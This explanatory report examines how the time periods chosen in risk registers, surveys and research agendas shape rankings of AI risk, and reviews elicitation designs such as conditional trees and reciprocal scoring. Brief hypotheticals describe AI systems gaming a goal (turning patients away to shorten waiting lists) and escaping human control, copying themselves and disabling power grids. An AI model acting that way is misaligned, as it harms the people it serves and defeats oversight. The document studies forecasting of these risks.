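Few people who act on experts' judgments see the individual probabilities. A minister reads a risk register, an executive reads a list of global risks, and a researcher choosing a project reads a laboratory's or funder's agenda. Each of these documents covers a particular time period, and changing that period can change which risk ranks first even if nobody revises a forecast.

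### Thirtieth over two years, fifth over ten

Every year the World Economic Forum surveys people in business, universities, government and civil society about 33 global risks. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. No other risk rose as many places between the two rankings.

Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey scored the "likely impact (severity)" of every risk from 1 to 7, once over two years and once over ten. The Forum then ranked the risks by their average scores for each period. It collected the responses in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of them, though only 1,105 people rated the severity of any risk. The largest group, 38%, came from business, so the ranking doesn't represent the opinion of AI specialists.

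"Likely impact" could mean how bad an event would be if it happened, or how much harm to expect once its probability is taken into account. In its notes on method, the Forum defines severity by the effect on populations, the economy and the environment, and doesn't mention probability. A respondent might think an AI disaster would be equally bad in 2027 and 2035 but much more likely in 2035. That person could reasonably give AI the same score for both periods, or a far higher score for the longer one.

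A risk's rank also depends on how people score the other risks. Biodiversity loss rose 24 places, from 26th to second, which was one place less than AI rose, and its severity score increased more than that of any other risk. Critical change to Earth systems rose from 24th to third, while "geoeconomic confrontation", such as the use of sanctions and supply chains as weapons, fell from first to 19th. AI therefore belongs to a group of risks that people expect to build up, and its rise doesn't require a special explanation about how people imagine distant technology.

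The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents ranked AI low over two years because they saw its risks as "still relatively distant" or as part of other, more current risks. The second explanation is plausible because AI contributes to both misinformation, which ranked second over two years, and cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth. Someone worried about deepfakes in the next election could have recorded that worry under misinformation, which would leave mostly later dangers under AI.

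Respondents also picked the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, and AI came eighth. It ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, but those rankings average scores, while the one-year ranking counts first choices. Only about 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, chose AI. If 50 people consider AI the greatest danger and almost everyone else considers it minor, AI will rank high in a count of first choices and low in an average. The difference between eighth and 30th is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of the time horizon.

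The five-year estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are easier to interpret, because they give the probability of outcomes of a stated size. But they can't show how the same experts would rank the 24 risks over 20 years.

### Two years for attacks, five for accidents

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, ranks the most serious risks facing the country on a grid of likelihood and impact. The government's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens at least once in the assessment period.

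The UK government used to assess the likelihood of every risk over two years, which critics thought was far too short. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one speaker quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, as saying, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The same speaker listed artificial general intelligence among the long-range risks that the government had assessed poorly. The astronomer Lord Rees argued that two-year likelihoods are not enough because threats such as engineered pandemics and cyberattacks may be rising every year. He wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead.

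A simple hazard-rate calculation supports Rees's point. Suppose two threats each have a 0.5% chance of happening this year. The first stays at 0.5%, while the second grows by a tenth every year. Over two years both have a chance of about 1%, so a planner could hardly tell them apart. Over 20 years the first has a chance of about 10% and the second about 25%. Estimates over short periods therefore barely reflect growth in the yearly risk, which is what worries people most about AI.

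The UK Government has since lengthened the period to five years for accidents, natural hazards and other non-malicious risks (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). It still assesses malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over two years, because they can change much more quickly.

That is a fair reason not to forecast attacks five years ahead. But the government then plots both kinds of risk on the same five-point likelihood scale and says this lets people compare them. The table shows what happens to an accident and an attack that have the same constant chance of occurring each year.

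| Chance each year | Attack, over two years | Score | Accident, over five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 3 | 9.6% | 4 |
| 4% | 7.8% | 4 | 18.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 19% | 4 | 41% | 5 |

In three of the four rows, the accident gets a higher score than an equally likely attack. The experts who supplied the probabilities may have made no mistake. The distortion arises when readers compare the scores, and the government could remove it by also printing a yearly figure. The distortion matters for AI because the government expects AI to make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and cyberattacks are among the risks assessed over the shorter period.

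The register mostly leaves out AI itself. The guide divides risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. AI is among the chronic risks, with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a companion to the register, covers 26 chronic risks and, according to the guide, uses a separate method.

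However, a loss of control over an advanced AI system might not be gradual. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the existing register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's AI risk register covered loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Readers of the main grid still can't compare loss of control with a pandemic, which the guide gives a 5–25% chance over five years and the highest impact score.

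A higher ranking wouldn't guarantee better preparation. In the UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the Lords committee whose report prompted the 2023 debate pointed out that the country was unprepared for COVID-19 even though a pandemic had been listed as one of its most significant risks for over a decade beforehand.

### Important, but not more valuable today

AI researchers also seem to separate how serious a problem is from whether to work on it now. In its survey, AI Impacts summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system told to shorten hospital waiting lists might do so by turning patients away. Russell's argument is an early statement of what people now call the alignment problem.

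In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%). Most (57%) also thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet Grace and colleagues found that respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

The two questions called for different comparisons, and this is the simplest alternative to the explanation that researchers neglect distant dangers. The importance question didn't require people to compare Russell's problem with anything unless they chose the top answer, while the value question asked them to compare it with "other problems in AI". A researcher who thinks that AI has twenty very important problems can call this one very important and still rate it no more valuable than the rest.

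Researchers may also have thought it was too early to work on the problem. The survey's combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, and researchers who accept that date might prefer to wait until they can study systems more like the dangerous ones. Or they may have thought the problem was too hard. If a year's work on it is likely to produce nothing, it can be better to work on a less important problem that they have a good chance of solving.

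Researchers may have been biased, agreeing that the problem was serious but giving it too little weight because its consequences seemed remote. Construal-level theory is consistent with this, since it holds that feasibility matters more in near-term decisions and the question was about working on the problem today. Discounting could have the same effect. But the answers don't distinguish either explanation from a sensible judgment that it is too early to work on the problem or that the problem is hard.

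Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. If researchers were holding back mainly because the danger was far off, work on Russell's problem should have become noticeably more attractive, but the pattern in 2023 was the same as in 2022. This is slight evidence against timing being the main reason, though 24 years is still a long wait and the two surveys had different respondents.

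A better test would randomly assign researchers to suppose that HLMI will arrive in 2035 or in 2065, then ask them to rate the value of working on the problem today. If the two groups gave similar ratings, the expected date would not be holding researchers back. If the 2035 group gave higher ratings, timing would matter, but we would still have to ask whether it mattered too much.

In the same survey, 70% of researchers said society should give AI safety research more priority than it currently does, up from 49% in 2016. This is compatible with their answers about Russell's problem. The question compared safety research with its present level, not with other research, and its examples included policy work and making AI systems easier to interpret, as well as research on existential risk. Half the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference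 to their answers. Someone who cares only about the next five years could therefore want more of this research without seeing Russell's problem as urgent.

The survey also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ordered the scenarios by extreme concern. The thirty-year period therefore didn't push present harms down the list, perhaps because it starts now and deepfakes were already common. Grace and colleagues note that they can't tell whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because they thought it especially likely or disastrous.

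### Near-term and long-term concerns

People who work on AI's effects have often split into a "near-term" camp, concerned with issues such as privacy and biased algorithms, and a "long-term" camp, concerned with far more capable systems. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called this divide a mistake and argued that the connections between the camps deserve more attention. For instance, how governments learn to hold a company responsible for a biased hiring program may affect how they deal with a much more powerful system later.

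Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone made a more basic objection in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that the labels combine several questions whose answers can vary independently: how capable the AI systems are, when the effects will occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. An AI-assisted biological attack next year would be uncertain but extreme, while damage to people's privacy that builds up until 2070 would be fairly predictable and perhaps moderate.

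People who prioritise "near-term" or "long-term" AI risk may be responding to something other than timing. A researcher may refuse to work on "long-term" risk because it seems speculative, in which case an earlier date would not change their mind. A funder may favour "long-term" work because they want to prevent the largest disasters, whenever they come. An experiment that compared attitudes to "near-term" and "long-term" risk would vary timing, severity and how speculative the risk seems all at once, so even a very large difference would reveal little about the effect of time.

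The labels have also become less accurate about timing. In 2019 it was natural to call a takeover by advanced AI a long-term concern. Many of the forecasts people now debate are for the next decade, and someone who expects that kind of AI by 2030 is thinking about the same period as a campaigner against biased algorithms.

Some critics of the "long-term" camp go further and argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

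Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate ones. Participants in general worried much more about the immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for immediate harms. Slovic and colleagues' "finite reservoir of concern" would suggest some crowding out, which did not occur here.

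But critics are often complaining about how institutions divide limited time and money. A person can worry more about every risk at once, whereas a parliament has a limited number of sitting days and a foundation has a limited budget. Researchers could test this complaint by showing officials or grant-makers different briefings and asking them to divide a fixed sum between present and future harms. The experiments also used only a few headlines, which can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Those headlines differed in content and severity as well as time horizon, so the experiments concern which topics people discuss and provide little evidence about horizon framing.

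### Hanson's case for waiting

Time horizons can shape a research agenda through explicit arguments about when to start. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson said that AI would eventually deserve a great deal of effort, but that 2019 was probably too early. He argued that people would know more later and would have more to spend if they saved their resources. He also thought that useful safety work usually needs a concrete design, just as engineers need the plans of a nuclear plant, rather than an abstract idea of one, to work out what happens if a particular pipe bursts.

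Hanson compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that building a research field makes sense only shortly before it is needed. He also worried that if enthusiasts keep announcing that the danger is near and it doesn't come, the public may ignore the warning when it is correct.

He still thought somebody always had to know enough to judge whether the time had come, and that perhaps a dozen people could do this, or a hundred if the work was interesting for other reasons. He also suggested a system for tracking progress, so that people would know when AI was getting close.

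Hanson accepted that waiting would be a mistake if AI arrived suddenly and could no longer be influenced afterwards. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on how the chance of AI arriving is spread over time. Suppose advanced AI is on average 200 years away. If it could appear all at once at any time, there is a 0.5% chance of it appearing next year, which Hanson agreed was high enough to justify doing something. If it needs thousands of small advances, it will take roughly 200 years, give or take some decades, and there is almost no chance of it appearing next year. Hanson expected small advances, because innovation in most fields has worked that way.

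This argument is coherent, and it would be unfair to call it short-sighted, but it depends almost entirely on the estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away. AI has advanced much faster than that, and researchers can now study failures in plenty of concrete systems. By Hanson's own test, it is now time for serious work, at least on problems that appear in those systems. A reader who rejected his conclusion in 2019 because it sounded complacent would have been right, but for a poor reason, since the weak point was the forecast.

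### How a timeline chooses a project

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes the opposite kind of agenda. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, shifted away from fully explaining neural networks and toward safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Full explanation had proved difficult, while work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text was progressing better. Anthropic was already using such tools in its monitoring, although the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

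A team that expects very powerful AI within a few years has a reason to prefer quick results, since a theory completed after it arrives may be too late. But a team with no opinion about timelines might also have switched from a struggling method to one that was working. Both reasons fit the 18-month period, and the change of direction can't show how much each one contributed.

A made-up example shows how much the timeline alone can matter. Suppose one project needs 20 years and would remove 10% of the risk from HLMI, while another needs 18 months and would remove 5%. Each is useful only if it is finished before HLMI arrives, so its value is the risk it would remove multiplied by the chance that HLMI has not arrived by the time the project is done.

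Respondents to AI Impacts' survey put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away under one question format and 34 years away under the other.

| Even chance of HLMI | 20-year project | 18-month project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 17 years | 4.4% | 4.7% | 18-month project |
| In 34 years | 6.7% | 4.9% | 20-year project |

A funder who believed the 17-year forecast would choose the quick project, and one who believed the 34-year forecast would choose the slow one. Neither would discount the future or make an arithmetic error, yet the wording of a survey question would have decided which project they funded. I chose numbers that make the two projects close, and with a bigger gap the wording would not change the choice. Real agendas also contain many projects, so a funder who was unsure about the timeline could support some quick projects and some slow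 ones.

### Looking for bias without an experiment

Nobody appears to have randomly varied the period in any of these rankings or agendas. The Forum's respondents saw both periods in one question, which may have encouraged them to give different scores. The Forum could test this by showing the two-year version to one random group and the ten-year version to another. Some difference between the groups would still be expected, since AI may well be more dangerous by 2036 than by 2028. The Forum couldn't calculate how large that difference should be from its 1-to-7 scale.

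The people who write these documents also choose the period to suit their purpose. An emergency planner wants a period of a few years because decisions about stockpiles and response teams have to be made now, while a research team trying to explain neural networks may want decades. If documents that cover short periods pay less attention to AI takeover than those that cover long ones, the short period may have led people to neglect takeover, or people who weren't thinking about takeover may have had no need for a long period.

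Readers can still find some errors from the documents alone. For example, anyone with the published scale can see that the UK mixed two-year and five-year likelihoods. Other errors would show up only over time. AI ranked sixth on the Forum's ten-year list in the previous edition and fifth in this one. If it stays near the top of that list and near the bottom of the two-year list until 2036, respondents will have kept expecting a danger within ten years that never seemed close. Good precautions might have kept it away, or the respondents might have been wrong about the technology. But they might also have been treating ten years as a period in which AI is always dangerous, whatever the year.

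## Question designs that reduce the distortion

Researchers can't tell from a single probability whether an expert thought about the time period, misread it or let its distance affect the answer. Several designs therefore collect more than one answer from each person and compare them. Others give forecasters a reason to answer carefully when nobody can score a question for decades, or help them imagine a distant date. Researchers have tried only some of these designs with AI experts.

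### Several periods on one screen

Nested periods all start today, so each one contains the shorter ones. Putting them on one screen is meant to reduce horizon insensitivity, and also the mistake of reading "within 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years from now". The expert fills in a probability for each period, and a computer works out what the answers imply for the years in between. If P1 is the probability by one date and P2 the probability by a date n years later, the implied yearly hazard between them is

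h = 1 − ((1 − P2) / (1 − P1))^(1/n)

Suppose an expert at the end of 2026 puts the risk at 5% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. These estimates imply a risk of about 0.21% a year until 2050 and 0.02% a year afterwards. The expert would see both annual figures on the screen, with a question about whether they expect the risk to fall tenfold. They could then confirm their answer, for example because they tie the risk to the arrival of superintelligence, or change it if they had not thought about the later decades.

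AI Impacts' respondents gave very different answers for two years and thirty years when they saw both periods together, which is encouraging. But a shared screen can also create artificial patterns. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project on oesophageal cancer in which medical experts marked several probabilities on one line and seemed to space the marks to look neat. An AI expert might similarly type 5%, 10% and 20% because the numbers make a pleasing series. Separate answer boxes may help. Giving a random group only one of the periods would also help, by showing how much the shared screen changes the answers.

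The feedback could also push estimates upward. A yearly risk of 0.1% looks negligible, and an expert may raise the estimate just to make it look like a real danger. Showing the risk per decade as well would make this less likely. Experts in the XPT answered questions about several dates, but nobody appears to have tested the feedback on AI experts.

### Both formats for every person

AI researchers expected to wait twice as long for HLMI when asked in the fixed-years format as in the fixed-probabilities format. Grace and colleagues gave each person only one format "to minimize confusion". A dual-format design gives every respondent both, so they have to confront any conflict between their own answers.

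Half the experts start with one question format and half with the other, and they switch after some unrelated questions. If an expert's answers conflict, the interviewer reads them back: "You gave 20% by 2040, but you also said the chance won't reach 20% until 2055." The expert then says which answer is closer to what they believe, and why. The researchers should keep everyone's first set of answers, because only those allow a clean comparison between the formats.

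In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 members of the public forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble, using two formats over a series of surveys. In one format people divided 100% among ranges of values, and in the other they gave the values that matched five fixed probabilities. People's accuracy was much more stable with fixed probabilities. The correlation between their scores in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58, compared with 0.26 when they divided 100% among ranges.

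That makes fixed probabilities better for finding out who forecasts well, but not more accurate on average, and it doesn't show that they give the right date for HLMI. Some people also gave values that fell where they should have risen, which suggests that they found the format confusing.

The fixed-probabilities format needs some changes when the question is about a catastrophe. A person who thinks the total risk is 3% has no sensible answer to "By what year will the chance reach 50%?" The question should use low probabilities, such as 1% and 5%, with a "never" button as easy to find as the box for the year. Reconciliation also has a weakness, because tired respondents may just pick the midpoint of their two answers. An expert who settles on 2047 because it is about halfway between 2040 and 2055 has become consistent without learning anything, so the interviewer has to ask for a reason.

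### Probability and value in separate questions

If temporal discounting leaks into probability estimates, or if experts asked about the "seriousness" of a risk mix up its likelihood and its importance, the obvious remedy is to ask about each thing separately. An interviewer can ask four questions:

- How likely is the catastrophe by a given date?
- If it happens, how many people will die?
- How much would a particular programme, such as doubling safety research for five years, reduce the probability?
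- How many deaths prevented in 2100 would be worth as much as 100 deaths prevented in 2030?

The last answer gives a discount rate. Someone who says 200 is discounting by about 1% a year, because a sum growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years.

Asking how likely a catastrophe is separately from how much the programme would reduce the risk can change which of two people appears more concerned. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 100 million people, and that the programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. Ben puts the chance of the same catastrophe at 1% but thinks the programme would remove half of it. The programme saves 100,000 lives in expectation by Ana's figures and 500,000 by Ben's, so Ben has five times as much reason to pay for it even though he thinks the risk is ten times smaller.

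Asking experts for the parts of a judgment as well as the whole is useful because the two often don't match, as the survey of economists on discounting showed. AI researchers have answered some of these questions. AI Impacts asked separately how important Stuart Russell's alignment problem was, how hard it was, and how valuable it was to work on, and the XPT's participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different risks. No published survey seems to have put all four questions to the same AI experts.

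Ezra Karger suggests another reason to ask about action directly. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he wondered whether people who disagree tenfold about the risk might still agree on policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm. If so, much of the argument over probabilities would matter less than it seems.

### Example odds

Many people have little intuition for very small probabilities. Karger mentioned that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. Showing people the odds of familiar rare events before they answer might help.

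The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. The Institute then went back to the same group with ten example probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

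The public's answers are very sensitive to how the question is asked, but we can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer to the truth, because either way of asking could have distorted the answers. When the researchers removed the examples with the lowest odds, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the page, so an analyst who multiplies that number by eight billion lives may be treating it as a more precise estimate than they intended.

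The experiment also changed two things at once by adding examples and replacing percentages with "1 in X". Persoskie and Downs (2015) examined both in the three studies of *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*. Examples of comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. But answers depended heavily on whether people had to write "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and the examples did not reduce that effect.

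According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), the "1 in x" format can also mislead readers, who may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The paper recommends giving the same figure in several forms. An AI survey could let experts type a percentage and immediately see it as a number of cases in 100,000.

Researchers can test which version produces better answers by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as Karger's example of the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Even a clear result should be applied to AI with care, because extinction has no known frequency and experts' reasons for expecting it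 are very different from mortality statistics.

As of the 2024 interview, the Institute had not tried example odds on superforecasters or experts. Their estimates would probably shift less than the public's, because many of them already had a number in mind. But the public's estimates shifted by six orders of magnitude, so a smaller shift could still be large. A trial should use examples that cover a similar period to the question. Someone asked about extinction by 2100 can sensibly compare it with the lifetime risk of death by lightning, but not with the risk on a single afternoon.

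### Conditional trees

An expert's estimate for 2100 is easier to examine if it is tied to earlier events. A conditional tree does this. The interviewer starts with the distant outcome, called the ultimate question, and asks the expert for a crux, which is an event that could happen by, say, 2030 and would change their estimate. The expert gives the probability of that event and a new estimate of the distant risk for each case, whether the event happens or not. The interviewer can then take either branch and ask what might happen next, which adds further cruxes to the tree.

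The numbers have to fit together. Let p be the probability of catastrophe by 2100 and q the probability of the crux. Let p₁ be the risk if the crux happens and p₀ the risk if it doesn't. Then

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Suppose an expert gives a 10% risk by 2100 and a 20% chance that AI systems will escape human control, even briefly, by 2030. The expert says the risk by 2100 would be 30% after an escape and 8% without one. Those answers imply a total risk of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 8%, or 12.4%, which doesn't match the original 10%, so the expert has to revise at least one answer. Lowering the 8% to 5%, for example, brings the total to 10%.

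The same figures show how informative the crux is. The estimate would rise by 20 points with an escape and fall by 5 without one, so it would move by 8 points on average (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). Researchers call this kind of measure the value of information. It is high only if the answer to a question is uncertain and would change the estimate substantially.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the method with 21 AI experts and some highly skilled generalist forecasters. They compared the resulting questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites, but this estimate relied on eight superforecasters' predictions of what they would come to believe. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a public version of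 the exercise. It lets anyone forecast the four most informative indicators and the ultimate question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

People sometimes mispredict what they will think after an event. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models come up with cruxes, avoids this problem by using forecasts made just before and just after each crux resolves. The method only requires waiting for the cruxes to resolve, and researchers could apply it to the AI experts' own trees in 2030.

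A tree alone does not remove the effect of horizon framing, because an expert who ignores the difference between 2050 and 2100 can ignore it on every branch. But it does make such an answer easier to question, since the expert has named the events that the danger depends on. The practical benefit is also limited. In the Institute's adversarial collaboration, the best crux for 2030 was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between sceptics and worried experts.

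### Scoring forecasts of other forecasts

Karger and colleagues suspected that forecasters give extreme answers about 2100 partly because they won't be around to be embarrassed if they're wrong. Reciprocal scoring is meant to restore some accountability. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay soon after both groups have answered, even if the question is about the next century.

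Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why this might produce honest forecasts. Imagine a forecaster who cares about being right and also about the prize. Let B be the forecaster's best estimate of the truth and M the median they expect from the other group. If errors cost more the larger they are, in proportion to their square, the best number to submit is

f = (αB + πM) / (α + π)

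where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π how much they care about the prize. If the other forecasters are competent and have similar evidence, M should be about the same as B. The forecaster then has no reason to submit anything other than B, and a bigger prize encourages more work.

When B and M differ, the best number to submit is no longer what the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10% (B), expects the other group to say 2% (M), and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. The best number to submit is then (10% + 3 × 2%) / 4, or 4%. The forecaster's answer has moved most of the way to the consensus, but their belief hasn't changed. This is a serious problem for questions about AI risk, where people disagree by a factor of a hundred or more.

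Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie predict deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if they all give the same number. They can win by all modelling carefully and saying 500 million, or by doing no work and all saying zero. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will do the work honestly, they have to do it too to win. Organisers can encourage honest work by recruiting people with good records, keeping team members anonymous and having judges reward good written reasons.

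Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if nobody in the other group has seen it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams help less with an unusual argument that only a few people find convincing.

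In a test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One random group could win $100 for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by lottery. The first two groups' typical errors were nearly identical, and smaller than the control group's. On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, the group scored on accuracy did slightly better.

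This is good evidence that people will try just as hard to match a respected panel as to match reality. However, the questions resolved within four weeks, and the participants were trying to match superforecasters, who are known to be good at such questions. No panel has a known record on questions about 2100. The experiment also didn't test whether rival camps would misjudge each other.

AI experts did use reciprocal scoring in the XPT. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Institute's summary of the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' views also gave lower estimates of risk. But people tend to assume that others agree with them, which helps anyone with typical opinions predict others' views, so the result does not establish that better judges are less worried. The safest arrangement is to ask experts for both their own estimate and a prediction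 of what others will say, and to give prizes only for the prediction.

### Premortems and written scenarios

If a distant date makes people forget practical details, researchers could ask for those details before asking for a number. One way to do this is a premortem, a term popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. An AI expert might be told, "It is 2051, and AI caused a catastrophe last year. Explain how it happened."

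The usual evidence for premortems is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They separated two things that a premortem combines, looking back from the future and treating the outcome as certain. People who treated the outcome as certain wrote longer explanations with more concrete events, while looking back made little difference. This suggests that the useful part of the instruction is "AI caused a catastrophe", and that the imaginary date adds little. The study measured people's explanations, so it can't show that a premortem makes probability estimates more accurate.

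Adding a specific scenario to a question could easily make experts' judgments worse. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. In 1982 they had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year, and another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%, even though the first question already covered a suspension that followed an invasion.

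Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If there is a 10% chance that a company loses control of an AI system, a 50% chance that the system then copies itself elsewhere, and a 20% chance that the copies then disable power grids, the whole story has a 1% chance of happening. A reader who finds it gripping may well put its probability at 10%.

After a premortem, in which the expert imagines that an AI catastrophe has happened by 2050 and explains how, the expert should also explain how the world reached 2051 without one. The interviewer should randomize which story comes first, then ask for the probability of any AI catastrophe by 2050 and the probability of the specific catastrophe the expert described. If the second probability is higher, the expert has committed the conjunction fallacy. If the overall estimate has risen since before the exercise, the expert may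 have thought of a real danger or may just have been carried away, so the interviewer should ask which new consideration raised it.

AI researchers write and read many scenarios, but there doesn't seem to be any published experiment that randomly assigned experts to write one before estimating the risk.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

A disagreement in 2025 shows how a question can go wrong when it combines scenarios with a way to score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute presented its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in *Introducing LEAP*. One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

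*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that the survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. The experts were therefore predicting a vote share, not giving the probability of rapid progress. The two numbers would be equal only by luck or under very special assumptions.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, which is the best answer under the Institute's scoring because it penalises the squared error. If the scoring had penalised the absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. The same belief could therefore produce an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring.

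Few people will do this sum in the middle of a survey, and the question was three and a half pages long. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many people answered which question, so the 23% can't safely be read as a probability or as a predicted vote share.

The Institute corrected the wording in its report. Karger defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question could never be scored, whereas a vote can. He added that asking about peers is useful if a stubborn panel member would say "rapid" whatever happens. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but thought this was the question most readers cared about.

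titotal's proposed repair is simple. Ask experts for their own probability of each scenario, then ask how the panel will vote. The Institute can score the second answer and publish the first.

Another critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that there was no option for less. A researcher on the project replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that the panel could understand this. Even so, the choice of scenarios may still have influenced the answers. Partition dependence would pull them towards a third for each scenario, or a quarter if there were a fourth called "almost no progress". The project could have tested for this effect by showing the four-scenario version to a random half of the panel.

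### Group protocols

Structured protocols organise how a group of experts makes its judgments. In IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", each expert first privately gives a low, a high and a best estimate. The facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates, the group discusses why they differ, and each expert privately estimates again. The facilitator then combines the final estimates, usually by averaging. An Australian team developed the protocol partly through a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence.

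SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgments. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the group discusses the curves. But the experts then agree on a single curve, meant to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

Both protocols should help with misunderstandings. If one expert says 2% by 2100 and another says 40%, the discussion may reveal that one was thinking of extinction and the other of any disaster, or that one had overlooked the date. SHELF's curves are especially useful for forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, since the facilitator can read a date and a probability from the same curve and check that the expert accepts both.

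Good evidence supports combining estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the XPT's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. But combining works because people's errors cancel out. If a question format leads everyone to give dates that are too late, the combined estimate will be too late as well.

The XPT is also the closest thing to a large trial of such a protocol on AI risk, because participants made private forecasts, discussed them and revised them. Karger reports that the median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts over the tournament, and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to attribute the changes to persuasion,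 because news about AI safety during those months could also have reassured people.

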